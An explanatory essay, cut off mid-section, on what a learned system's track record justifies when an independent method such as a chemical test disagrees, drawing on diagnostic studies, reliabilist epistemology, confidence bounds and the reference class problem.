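# When an independent method disagrees with a learned system that has a good track record

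## The question and the terms it needs

A learned system is a computer program that engineers build by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing out rules. Image classifiers, language models and many newer weather models are learned systems. Hardly anybody can follow how such a program gets from its input to its answer, so people who trust one usually do so because of its track record, meaning that most of its past outputs were right. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, deals with what such a record entitles someone to believe. The question becomes pressing when a second method that works differently gives a different answer.

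Suppose a doctor runs a patient's chest scan through a classifier, system A, and the result is positive for a disease. A chemical test for the same disease, method B, is negative. In the same 1,000 earlier patients, A was wrong about 20 and B about 100. What is the doctor justified in believing about this patient?

If the doctor had to choose between the two methods with nothing else to go on, A would be the sensible choice because it has the better record. But she can also withhold judgement or order another test. Whether she should depends on how sure of A she can still be after the disagreement, which a rule of always trusting the better record doesn't settle. The rule also makes B useless, because anyone who follows it will never catch any of A's 20 errors. The doctor can't tell from the disagreement alone which method is wrong. The two error counts limit how often A turns out to be right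 when the methods disagree, but finding the exact figure also requires counting the patients on whom both methods failed.

A count of errors also doesn't show which kind they are. Nearly all of B's 100 errors might be misses, sick people whose test came back no, and then a no from B would be much less reliable than a yes. Medical researchers therefore report two figures for a test. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of reporting rules for studies of diagnostic tests, defines sensitivity as the proportion of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity as the proportion of people without it who test negative.

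Disagreements like the doctor's happen in practice. *Computer-aided detection thresholds can guide repeat rapid molecular testing in TB screening* (Datta, Story and colleagues, 2026) describes a door-to-door tuberculosis campaign in rural Haryana, India, in which 1,460 people had a chest X-ray that suggested the disease but a negative result on a rapid molecular test of their sputum. Software had flagged nearly three-quarters of all the suspicious X-rays, and clinicians had flagged the rest. When 711 of these people took the molecular test again, 17 tested positive, and all 17 had high scores from the software. The molecular test may still have been wrong about some of the other 694, because a second run of a test shares the weaknesses of the first, and early disease can leave too little bacterial DNA in the sputum for any test of this type to detect, as Datta and colleagues point out.

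A cohort from Cape Town shows how much such a test can miss. In *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, Esmail, Thienemann and colleagues (2026) examined 250 adults who had no symptoms but shared a home with a tuberculosis patient. Six had confirmed tuberculosis at the start. The molecular test, run on sputum they could cough up unaided, found one of the six. Four were found only after the researchers induced more sputum and cultured several samples. The test may also have given false positives, since four other people tested positive on it but negative on culture, and came to no harm without treatment. The one-in-six figure comes from very few cases and a different population, so it should not be applied to the villagers of Haryana, but the cohort does show that a chemical test cannot be assumed to be correct.

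### Three questions that run together

The doctor's puzzle raises three separate questions. Was she justified in believing the patient ill before B's result arrived? Does B's result remove that justification? How does anyone know that A was wrong on 20 patients and B on 100?

The answers can vary independently. At nine o'clock, with only the scan, the doctor may have been justified in believing that the patient was ill. At ten, when she also has the chemical test result, she may no longer be justified, although nothing about A has changed. If the patient then turns out to be healthy, that doesn't show that she was careless at nine. All of this also assumes the two error counts, which somebody had to establish by some method.

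When two methods disagree, someone has to decide which one to count as wrong. The review *Role of Chest Computed Tomography versus Real Time Reverse Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* summarises an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a study by Ai and colleagues of 1,014 patients with suspected infection. Of these patients, 308 had a CT scan that suggested COVID-19 but a negative RT-PCR test, which looks for the virus's genetic material. Only 21 had a clear scan and a positive test. Human readers judged those scans, but a program's reading can conflict with RT-PCR in the same way. *Accuracy of deep learning-based computed tomography diagnostic system for COVID-19* evaluated a learned CT reader called Ali-M3 using RT-PCR as the standard, so it counted a positive reading with a negative swab as the program's error.

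That may have been a reasonable choice, but under such a rule "A was wrong on 20" means only "A disagreed with B on 20", and more data of the same sort could never show that A was right when the two disagreed. The errors in the running example can't have been counted this way, because B has 100 of its own. Some third source must have judged both methods, and the two counts are only as reliable as that source.

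### What makes a learned system opaque

The process engineers use to build a classifier is well understood. They feed it thousands of scans, each labeled "disease" or "no disease". A formula called the loss function measures how far the program's outputs are from the labels. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each of the program's internal numbers, called weights, would affect that distance. The engineers' code shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then repeats the process many times. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) notes that students in a first class on machine learning often have to write this procedure themselves.

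Training produces a very large set of numbers, the weights. In general, nobody can work out from the weights, in terms a person could understand, what rules the trained network follows when it answers yes to a scan. Even a perfect understanding of the training wouldn't help the doctor, because her problem is with the trained network.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for this kind of problem in his work on computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) traces the idea from Humphreys to a later refinement by Kathleen Creel, who distinguishes between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing how a particular run went, including the hardware and input data. A hospital's technicians might know the code and the machine well but not understand how the algorithm works as a whole. A system can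 also be opaque to only some of the people involved. For example, the maker may know which hospitals supplied the training scans, while the doctor doesn't.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, distinguishes two senses in which an algorithm can be opaque. In the first, the algorithm has so many interacting parts that little can be said about why it behaves as it does. The second concerns human limits, because no person or group can tell which of those parts mattered to a given output. Software can ease the second difficulty somewhat. A tool called LIME fits a small, readable model around a single prediction, so that a doctor can see, for example, that sneezing and headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it. This is useful, but it explains only what influenced the program's output, and the diagnosis may still be wrong.

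*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that opacity matters chiefly when people treat a network's output as a claim that needs justification, or base a high-stakes decision on it. In Haryana the software mostly helped to decide who should give a sputum sample, so nobody had to believe its output. The doctor who has one yes and one no is in a different position, because she has to decide whether to accept A's output. The same paper grants that validation in situations like hers will mostly require access to the network's logic. Durán rejects this, arguing that evidence from outside the algorithm can justify belief in its output without anyone examining its internal logic.

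### Justification, and who needs to have the grounds

A belief can be true without being justified. If the doctor had tossed a coin, got heads for "ill" and happened to be right, her belief would be true, but she could as easily have got tails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* uses guesses like this to show why truth alone doesn't amount to knowledge. A belief can also be justified but false, as when a careful doctor with good evidence is wrong. Still, a justified belief is much more likely to be true than an unjustified one. Justification comes in degrees, so B's no might weaken the doctor's justification without destroying it.

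Philosophers distinguish having good grounds for a belief from holding the belief because of those grounds. A doctor might know A's record but believe the patient is ill only because she always fears the worst. She has good grounds for her belief, but she doesn't base it on them. The question of what the doctor *may* believe is about the grounds she has.

Internalists and externalists disagree about where those grounds must be. Internalists hold that everything relevant to justification lies within the believer's own perspective. On the most common version, she must be able to identify her grounds by reflection; on another, they need only be part of her mental life. On both versions, two people with identical mental lives are justified in exactly the same beliefs. Externalists deny this, because they think something outside the believer's perspective can make a difference, most often whether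 the process that produced the belief actually tends to produce true ones. Reliabilism is the best-known theory of this type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), David Armstrong compared such a belief to a good thermometer, which indicates the temperature without any understanding of how it does so.

Laurence BonJour's case against externalism uses the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one, or that clairvoyance is even possible. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was clearly unjustified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, some externalists reply that it is justified, while others say justification requires both reliability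 and a suitable inner condition, which is still an externalist view. The example of chicken-sexers is more favorable to externalism. They reliably sort male from female chicks but can't say how, and many people would credit them with knowledge, if not with justified belief. Externalism can explain why justified beliefs tend to be true, but only by neglecting the subject's own perspective (Vahid 2017, *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*).

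Suppose two doctors use the same classifier, A. One has read the validation study and knows about the 20 errors in 1,000. The other found the software on her computer and just believes its output. If A is reliable, a simple externalist treats the two doctors alike. An internalist sees a large difference, because the second doctor is uncomfortably close to Norman, while the first can state a reason for trusting A even though she has no idea how it works.

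The word "internal" has a second use in the literature on algorithms. When Durán contrasts internal with external justification, he means inside or outside the *algorithm*, whereas epistemologists mean inside or outside the *believer's* perspective. A's record is therefore external in Durán's sense, but internal in the epistemologists' sense for a doctor who has read it. So opacity alone doesn't defeat internalism about learned systems. An internalist will look for the doctor's grounds in the record instead of the mechanism, and will then ask what grounds the doctor has for trusting the record.

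### Terms for the record

A system's track record is its past outputs, together with verdicts on whether each was right. A's track record consists of 1,000 answers, of which 980 were judged right and 20 were judged wrong. If nobody had checked the answers, they would only be a history of use.

A method's reliability is the share of its outputs that are right over a stated class of cases. Its record is evidence of its reliability, but an unreliable method can still have a good record. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, for example, will be right every time in a room kept at 20 degrees. For this reason some philosophers, including Durán, treat reliability as a propensity, meaning how the method would perform across a suitable range of cases, rather than how often it has succeeded. Reliability also depends on which class of cases is chosen. According to Bossuyt and colleagues, it is well established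 that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had.

The reference standard is the method whose answers count as true when researchers score another method. RT-PCR had this role for Ali-M3. A reference standard is ordinarily the best method available, and only an error-free one would deserve the name "gold standard". Researchers often use a much weaker one. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of programs that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them the standard was a human reading of the same image the program received, and in one more the standard was unclear. If the image doesn't show the lesion, the reader and the program can both miss it, and the program's answer is then scored as correct. One family of products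 found 92.3% of lesions when the standard was a human reading of the same image, and 47.9% of affected teeth when specialists read separate three-dimensional scans, though Alkhattab and Bokhary warn that the two studies differed in other ways as well. The reporting rules ask researchers to describe their reference standard and say why they chose it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) has since added 18 new or modified items for AI tests.

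Self-evaluation is a system's own statement of how good its output is. For example, A might print "yes, 97%" under the scan, or a language model might give its own essay a mark out of ten.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If A gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers, it is well calibrated at that level if about 90 are right, and overconfident if only 70 are. Calibration differs from reliability. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on half the days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

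A program's score isn't necessarily a confidence, even if it looks like a probability. The X-ray program in Haryana gives a score from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.9 looks like a 90% chance of tuberculosis. Among people who scored at least 0.9 after a negative molecular test, fewer than 5 in 100 tested positive on a second one. Part of the gap may come from cases that the molecular test missed twice, and the earlier negative result had already made tuberculosis less likely in this group. But scoring scales also differ between programs. For two X-ray programs that Esmail and colleagues used, the makers recommend a sputum test at scores of 0.5 or higher on a scale of 0 to 1 for one, and 15 or higher on a scale of 0 to 100 for the other. To learn what either score means for a patient, someone has to compare past scores with verdicts that didn't come from the program.

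## What a good track record justifies

At nine o'clock the doctor has only system A's yes and its record to go on. There are two ways she could be justified in believing that her patient is ill. On the externalist account, she is justified if A does in fact give right answers in most cases, and the record matters only because it is how people find out that A is reliable. On the inductive account, the record itself is her evidence. A was right about 98% of past patients and this patient resembles them, so A is probably right again.

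As long as A is reliable and the doctor has read its record, both routes lead to the same belief, which makes them easy to confuse. They give different results when a reliable system has no record. Suppose engineers have just trained a classifier that would classify 98% of patients correctly, but nobody has tested it. A doctor who believes its first answer is justified on the externalist route but not on the inductive one, because she has no past cases to reason from. The routes also differ when an unreliable system has a good record. A program that does no better than a coin flip will get ten patients in a row right about once in a thousand tries. A doctor who saw only those ten answers would have some evidence for trusting the program, even though it is unreliable.

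### Goldman's process reliabilism

*What Is Justified Belief?*, published by Alvin Goldman in 1979, gave the externalist route its standard form. Goldman observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. He concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. In his first version of the principle, a belief is justified at a given time if a reliable cognitive process causes someone to hold it at that time.

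Reasoning makes trouble for this version. Even flawless logic produces false beliefs when someone starts from false premises, and that is no reason to call the logic unreliable. Goldman therefore splits the principle in two:

- If a belief results directly from a process that takes no beliefs as input, and the process is reliable, the belief is justified.
- If a belief results directly from a process that does take beliefs as input, it is justified provided that those beliefs are justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true.

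The only other condition for a belief to be justified concerns processes the believer should have used, and it becomes important once B returns a no.

Goldman deliberately leaves parts of this vague because he wants to capture the ordinary idea of justification, which he thinks is vague. He doesn't say how reliable a process must be, only that it need not be perfect. He also doesn't decide whether reliability means the share of a process's beliefs that are actually true in the long run or its propensity to produce true beliefs. But he is definite that people can have justified beliefs without knowing that they are justified. For example, someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence and has since forgotten the evidence is still justified in believing it, even though she couldn't defend the belief.

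It is not obvious that this theory covers the doctor. Goldman uses "process" to mean something that happens in the believer's nervous system, and A runs on a computer. The process in the doctor's head is reading the screen and inferring from A's positive result that the patient is ill. If A is reliable, her reasoning is conditionally reliable, because its conclusion is usually true when its premise is. But Goldman considers a similar habit, believing whatever the Pope asserts, and thinks the resulting beliefs would be unjustified even if the Pope were infallible. He tentatively suggests that a process should count only if it can work on beliefs with any content. Believing whatever A prints fails that test as clearly as the Pope habit does, so the theory as it stands may not count a doctor's belief as justified if she simply believes the software.

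The doctor who has read the record is better off because she infers from a large sample of past cases. If the sample is random or varied, Goldman would count her inference as reliable. Her belief is then justified because she reasons well from premises she is justified in accepting, even if A was merely lucky with all 1,000 patients. The inductive route fits Goldman's theory, but the process that has to be reliable is the doctor's reasoning, not A. Goldman makes the same distinction in a note about an imaginary world where wishes usually come true. People there who had learned this from experience could rely on it without philosophical difficulty, and the hard case is someone who just wishes without having learned this.

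### Durán's computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, extend the externalist approach to machines by applying Goldman's principle to computer simulations instead of mental processes. A large simulation runs through far more steps than a person could check, so if justified belief in a result required checking them, nobody would be justified in believing what such simulations produce. Durán and Formanek argue that someone who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified, even without following the steps.

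They then have to explain what makes a simulation reliable, and name four sources:

- Verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing and see which results all of them share.
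- A history of successful and failed implementations, from which programmers learn which techniques to reuse.
- The knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and know roughly what range of results to expect.

Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but say they have no way to measure how much reliability each source adds.

Robustness analysis is the item on this list that comes closest to using a method B. Durán and Formanek's example is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One modelled individual people, and the other modelled whole populations linked by travel. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which supported that date. The population model's estimate of the share of people affected was 5 to 10% higher, and the modellers traced the difference to its assumption that everyone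 within a population mixes evenly.

Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman by requiring researchers to show that the sources are reliable. Goldman doesn't require anyone to show that a process is reliable. For Durán and Formanek, a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for thinking that it works. One of their examples is a simulation of segregation that starts from random distributions. If the random-number generator isn't really random, nobody should trust the results. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. The requirement also makes their view less externalist than its name suggests, because a researcher who has to give reasons is partly relying on the inductive route.

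In the 2026 printed version of *Beyond transparency*, Durán extends the view to learned systems. A person is now justified in believing an output if *and only if* a reliable algorithmic system generated it, where the 2018 version only had "if". A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in line with a range of what Durán calls reliability indicators. These are methods, measurements, practices and kinds of expertise that lend reliability to a system, and he sorts them into three types:

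| Type of indicator | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | How well the program does its task | Error rates, validation, handling of data |
| Scientific practice | Whether sound concepts, theories and expertise went into it | Domain experts on the team, links to established theory |
| Social construction of reliability | Whether the relevant communities accept it and its outputs after scrutiny | Replication, published criticism, debate |

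Durán's main example of why technical performance isn't enough is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original score was not an artefact. Durán still calls the network unreliable because it has no connection with what researchers know about crime, and because "criminal" is a social and legal category that nobody can infer from a face.

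Durán is surely right that nobody should believe the network's outputs, but the example is awkward for a reliabilist. He doubts that the network's score would hold up on a larger and more varied set of faces. If the score didn't hold up, the network would be unreliable in the ordinary sense, and a better test would show this without the other indicators. If it did, the network would be right most of the time, which is how Durán defines reliability.

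Other examples better support the wider list. Durán describes a network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The finding was statistically accurate, but physicians assumed that the predictions described patients who had all received the same care, when care had varied with the patient's background. A doctor who gave asthma patients less care because of the low score could have done great harm, and she could not have discovered the danger by counting the network's errors on past patients. The drug-discovery program BenevolentAI proposed an arthritis drug, baricitinib, for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken antiviral defences, which is a particular danger for people with poor immune systems. The team behind the proposal largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. Specialists had to argue in public to establish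 which patients the output was acceptable for.

Durán gives no formula for combining indicators. Each comes in degrees, and its weight depends on the system, its purpose and the community that uses it. Good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, and he thinks even technical and scientific indicators together are sometimes not enough. He leaves open what to do when indicators conflict.

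On Durán's view, an occasional wrong output is no objection to a system's reliability, so A's 20 errors don't count against it. If errors persist, the system's tendency to be right has changed, it becomes unreliable, and people are no longer justified in believing its outputs, though Durán names no threshold. If the hospital instead learned that 200 of A's 1,000 test patients had also been in A's training data, the validation study would count for less. But Durán treats no indicator of reliability as all-or-nothing, so the doctor's justification would weaken by an amount that depends on what else supports A. It is easier to judge a system when many indicators fail together, as they did with Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little to catch critical bugs, its error messages were cryptic, its operators lacked the training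 to respond to them, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

The idea of an indicator is ambiguous, though. Good training data make a classifier more reliable, while a validation study only gives people evidence about its reliability. Durán allows for both kinds of indicator and takes no firm position on how they confer reliability. The difference matters to the doctor because an indicator that works as evidence helps her only if she, or someone she relies on, knows about it. For her, computational reliabilism becomes a version of the inductive route that draws on more evidence than a count of errors.

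### Decisions that need more than a reliable system

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept reliabilism about belief but reject it as a sufficient basis for decisions about people. They claim that anyone who uses a black-box model's outputs is already a reliabilist in practice, since no other justification is available, and they think this is fine for belief. They compare a well-trained bird classifier to an expert bird-watcher who, like the chicken-sexers, can't fully explain how she recognises a flycatcher but is justified in believing that it is one. So a lack of explanation doesn't by itself make belief in an output unjustified.

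Their next premise is that some outputs feed into decisions that change people's lives, such as the scores from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. They argue that such decisions need a moral justification, which has its own conditions: the person affected must be able to contest the decision, and somebody must be answerable for it. Courts, hospitals and banks have procedures for both, which a black box lacks even if it is reliable. A prisoner can't explain extenuating circumstances to the model. Even if the model is right about the rate of re-arrest among 10,000 prisoners, it doesn't explain why this one would be re-arrested. Smart and colleagues conclude that in these settings people must build a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model, designed and tested to ensure that decisions are contestable and someone is accountable.

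A reliabilist can accept most of this. Reliabilism is about belief, and a judge may justifiably believe that a prisoner is high-risk without being entitled to keep him in jail for it. The argument's weakest step is inferring from the model's opacity that nobody can contest its output. A prisoner whose file contains someone else's conviction can challenge his score without knowing the model's weights, and a judge can consider circumstances that the model never received. But the prisoner can't easily challenge how the model weighed the facts it had. The argument therefore strongly supports the wrapper, but gives less support to requiring the model to be transparent. Reliabilists also have their own reason to want the wrapper. Challenges reveal errors, so the record of a system that nobody could challenge would tend to overstate its reliability.

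### Duede's case against past success alone

Smart and colleagues don't dispute the link between reliability and belief. The philosopher Eamon Duede, who also wrote *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, questions whether a track record can establish reliability at all. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), he asks what entitles scientists to rely on deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers. He assumes that scientists can be entitled to rely on them, but denies that past success is enough, and calls the attempt to rely on it alone "brute inductive".

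The record of deep learning in general is no use, because nobody has a list of the countless failed attempts to train a model, and those failures wouldn't count against a particular model that works. The record of one particular model looks more promising. Against it Duede argues as follows:

1. A model's test score shows how it does on cases from the same source as its training data.
2. To rely on the model, people need it to do as well on the cases they will meet, and scientists don't yet understand when deep learning models carry over to new cases and when they don't.
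3. Training can yield many models with equally good test scores that behave very differently in use. This is known as underspecification.
4. In many fields unusual cases are common when taken together, though each is rare. Such data have a "fat-tailed" distribution. Even a test set with many unusual cases will miss many others.
5. To pick out the models that will hold up, scientists would need to know what patterns the models rely on, and opacity prevents this.

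So the score alone can't justify the belief that a model is reliable. Duede concludes that the justification must come from somewhere else, not that such models are unreliable.

He looks for it first in scientific instruments. People could trust a mercury thermometer or Galileo's telescope before anyone fully understood them, because a physical process connected the instrument to what it measured. A trained network is a mathematical function, and no such process connects its output to the world. Computer simulations are also mathematical, but scientists know the principles they build into a simulation and when those principles apply. Nobody knows the corresponding principles for a trained network, if there are any.

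Duede then considers whether scientists can treat the model as an expert. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because somebody has checked the proof. Such a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them, and tools that explain single predictions only estimate how the output would change if the input changed. Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning needs a new kind of justification. He expects it to come from studying models by observation and experiment, as scientists study nature, though he grants that the techniques are immature.

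An externalist could object that Duede's premises concern whether scientists can tell that a model is reliable, which externalism doesn't require. This is correct, but it gives little help to a doctor wondering whether to rely on A, since it tells her only that she would be justified if A were reliable. A reliabilist like Durán can give a better answer by agreeing that a test score isn't enough and pointing to the other indicators, so he and Duede are closer on this point than they might seem.

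A track record can also justify more than Duede allows if the test cases come from the same source as the new ones. His argument is strongest when the sources differ. Suppose instead that A's 1,000 patients are a random sample of the people on whom the hospital uses it. Then it hardly matters that training could have produced other models with the same score, because the hospital tested this one on the population it serves. If one patient in fifty is unusual in some way, about one in fifty in the sample will be too, and the error count will include A's mistakes on them. The count treats trivial and fatal mistakes alike, so it can hide what Humphreys calls "statistically insignificant but serious errors". But anyone can use the size of the record to calculate a limit on how often A is likely to err.

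### How much a record of a given length shows

If a system has made no errors in 300 independent cases, its true error rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. A system with a 1% error rate would get all 300 cases right with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a system with a higher error rate would do so even less often.

For a record of *n* cases with no errors, the limit is the error rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless the record is short, this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

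| Cases without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system with one error needs more cases, about 475, to support the same 1% limit. A's 20 errors in 1,000 cases are consistent with a true error rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%, and B's 100 errors with a rate of about 8% to 12%. These ranges are far apart, so luck is unlikely to explain A's better record.

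The 95% describes the method, which sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system's error rate is below 1% may differ, because it also depends on which error rates seemed likely before the test. If they all seemed equally likely, 300 clean cases make that probability about 95%. Someone with good reason to suspect the system would want a longer record.

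The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 scans come from 30 patients, ten from each, and A tends to get all or none of a patient's scans right, the record gives little more evidence than 30 independent cases would, and the limit rises towards 9.5%. The cases must also be a random sample of those on which people will use the system, and the verdicts must be right. If the checkers notice only half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 2%.

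A clean record is also weak evidence if someone picked the system because of it. Suppose a company tests 20 programs, each with a true error rate of 1%, on separate sets of 300 cases. The chance that at least one program makes no errors is about 63%, and if the company publishes only that one, its record means very little. So the failed attempts that Duede mentions can matter even to someone who cares about a single model.

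### When the system or its patients change

Finally, the calculation assumes that the system hasn't changed since it earned its record. When engineers retrain a classifier or change its settings, the new program may answer some cases differently, and strictly speaking it has no record. This matters in practice because underspecification allows a retrained model to match the old one's test score and still behave differently in use. A hospital that rents A as an online service may not find out that the maker has replaced it.

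The two routes also lead to different conclusions if an update makes A much worse and the doctor has no way of knowing. On the externalist route she loses her justification at once, although nothing has changed from her point of view, while on the inductive route she keeps it until she has some reason to think the program is different. Durán's definition requires people to both build and maintain a system in line with the indicators, so it gives the hospital a reason to repeat its checks after each update.

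The hospital can sometimes use the old version's track record to assess the new one. It can run both versions on a random sample of its scans. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ, so its error rate can't exceed the old error rate plus the rate at which they differ. If the old version got 300 cases right without an error, and the two versions then agree on another 300, each of those rates is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The new version's error rate is then below about 2%, with 90% confidence because either limit could be wrong. Nobody needs to know the right answers for the second 300 cases, so this takes much less work than a new validation study.

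A record can become outdated even if nobody changes the program. Smart and colleagues warn reliabilists in particular to watch for changes in the population and to keep checking that a model still fits the people it is used on. Suppose 100 of A's 1,000 past patients were ill, and A missed 11 of them and wrongly flagged 9 of the 900 healthy patients. Then an outbreak begins, and half of the new patients are ill. If A still misses 11% of the ill and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy, it will make 60 errors in every 1,000 cases instead of 20.

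## Which part of the record applies to the case in hand

A's 98% is an average over 1,000 patients, but the doctor is treating only one. Suppose he is 78 and too weak to leave his bed, so a nurse scanned him with a portable machine, and A flagged him as ill. The doctor can describe his case in several accurate ways, and A's record gives a different figure for each. The table uses the split from the outbreak example, in which A missed 11 of 100 ill patients and wrongly flagged 9 of 900 healthy ones, and adds two invented rows for the portable machine.

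| Past cases | Number | A's errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| Patients whom A called ill | 98 | 9 | 91% |
| Patients scanned with the portable machine | 40 | 6 | 85% |
| Patients over 75 scanned with the portable machine | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The arithmetic in all of these rows is correct. The doctor still has to decide how much to trust this one answer, so she needs a reason to prefer one row to the others.

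### The generality problem

Reliabilism has the same difficulty in a general form. Only a type of process can be right in a certain share of cases, because a single act of forming a belief happens just once, and each act belongs to many types. Goldman noticed this in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman turned it into a standard objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith sees a maple through a window and believes that there is a maple nearby. He has used his eyesight, and he has also identified a tree's species from the shape of its leaves. Those types differ in reliability. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory doesn't settle whether Smith is justified.

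Very broad and very narrow types both give bad results. If the type is just eyesight, a belief from a clear view and a belief from a glimpse in fog come out equally justified. If the type is so narrow that it has only one instance, its reliability depends entirely on whether that one belief is true, so all and only true beliefs come out justified. Conee and Feldman asked for a rule that picks the type in a principled way, gives defensible verdicts and keeps to the spirit of reliabilism. They argued that no rule proposed so far met all three conditions.

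William Alston replies in *How to Think about Reliability* (1995) that the relevant type is the function the mind actually uses to turn a certain kind of input into a belief. If we apply this to A, the function is the trained network, which uses the same weights on every scan, so the doctor should use the 98%. This advice is clear, but following it means ignoring the portable machine, which most people would think is the most worrying thing about the case.

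James Beebe (2004), in *The Generality Problem, Statistical Relevance and the Tri-Level Hypothesis*, adds a statistical step. His rule starts with all the cases that the same procedure handles, splits them wherever a split changes the error rate, and stops when no further split does. A was wrong on 6 of 40 portable scans and on only 14 of the other 960, a tenfold difference that luck is unlikely to explain, so by this rule the doctor should use the 85% for portable scans. But Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that the rule either fails to pick out a type or makes every type always right or always wrong. A program like A normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same scan, so a detailed enough description of the scans will always separate its successes from its failures. The rule therefore needs a limit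 on which descriptions are allowed, and choosing that limit brings back the original problem.

Juan Comesaña argues in *A Well-Founded Solution to the Generality Problem* (2006) that the relevant type is instead forming a certain belief on the basis of certain evidence. A doctor who has seen only the word "yes" should use the 91%, because the 98% includes 902 patients who got a no. If she also takes the portable machine into account, she should use the figure for yeses from portable scans. This seems the most useful advice so far, since it ties the figure to information she has when she decides. But the more she knows about the patient, the fewer past cases match, and eventually none do.

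Mark Heller (1995), in *The Simple Solution to the Problem of Generality*, argues that no single type is right for every purpose, and that the context in which someone asks about reliability determines which one to use. A manager deciding whether to buy A for the whole hospital can use the 98% figure, but a doctor treating a bedridden man can't. This is sensible, but the doctor still has to work out which differences matter for her purpose.

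Reliabilism's critics face the generality problem too, as Michael Bishop argues in *Why the Generality Problem Is Everybody's Problem* (2010). The inductive route from the last section is an example. A doctor who reasons that A was usually right about patients like this one has to say in which respects those patients were like him.

### The reference class problem

John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any person belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and that each gives a different estimate of how long he will live. This is the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

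In the doctor's table this rules out the last row. Five cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%, so the 100% is almost no evidence of how accurate A is on such cases. The 40 portable scans are better evidence, although with 6 errors in 40 the error rate could still be anywhere from roughly 6% to 30%. Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how many cases are enough. It also doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with A's yeses and the portable scans. Statisticians often compromise by moving a small group's error rate towards the overall rate, and they move it further when the group is smaller. The doctor would then expect A to be wrong on somewhat fewer than 15% of portable scans, but on far more than 2%.

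In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the problem arises on every major account of what probabilities are. He thinks part of it goes away once people accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. The 98% and the 85% are then correct answers to different questions, but the doctor still has to choose which figure to act on.

### When the new cases differ from the old ones

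"Distribution shift" means that the cases a system is used on differ from those it was trained and tested on. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes, as in the outbreak example, and anyone can calculate the new error rate from the old record. The problem is harder when the new cases have a feature that no past case had, such as a new type of scanner. No row of the record then matches, so the doctor has to use a broader row and assume that the new feature makes no difference.

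Weather forecasting has produced a detailed public dispute about this harder situation. A temperature that breaks the local record is, by definition, higher than any for that place in a learned system's training data.

### AI models and record-breaking weather

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate what happens next. The best known is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi don't contain those equations. They were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (called a reanalysis) that combines observations with an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model.

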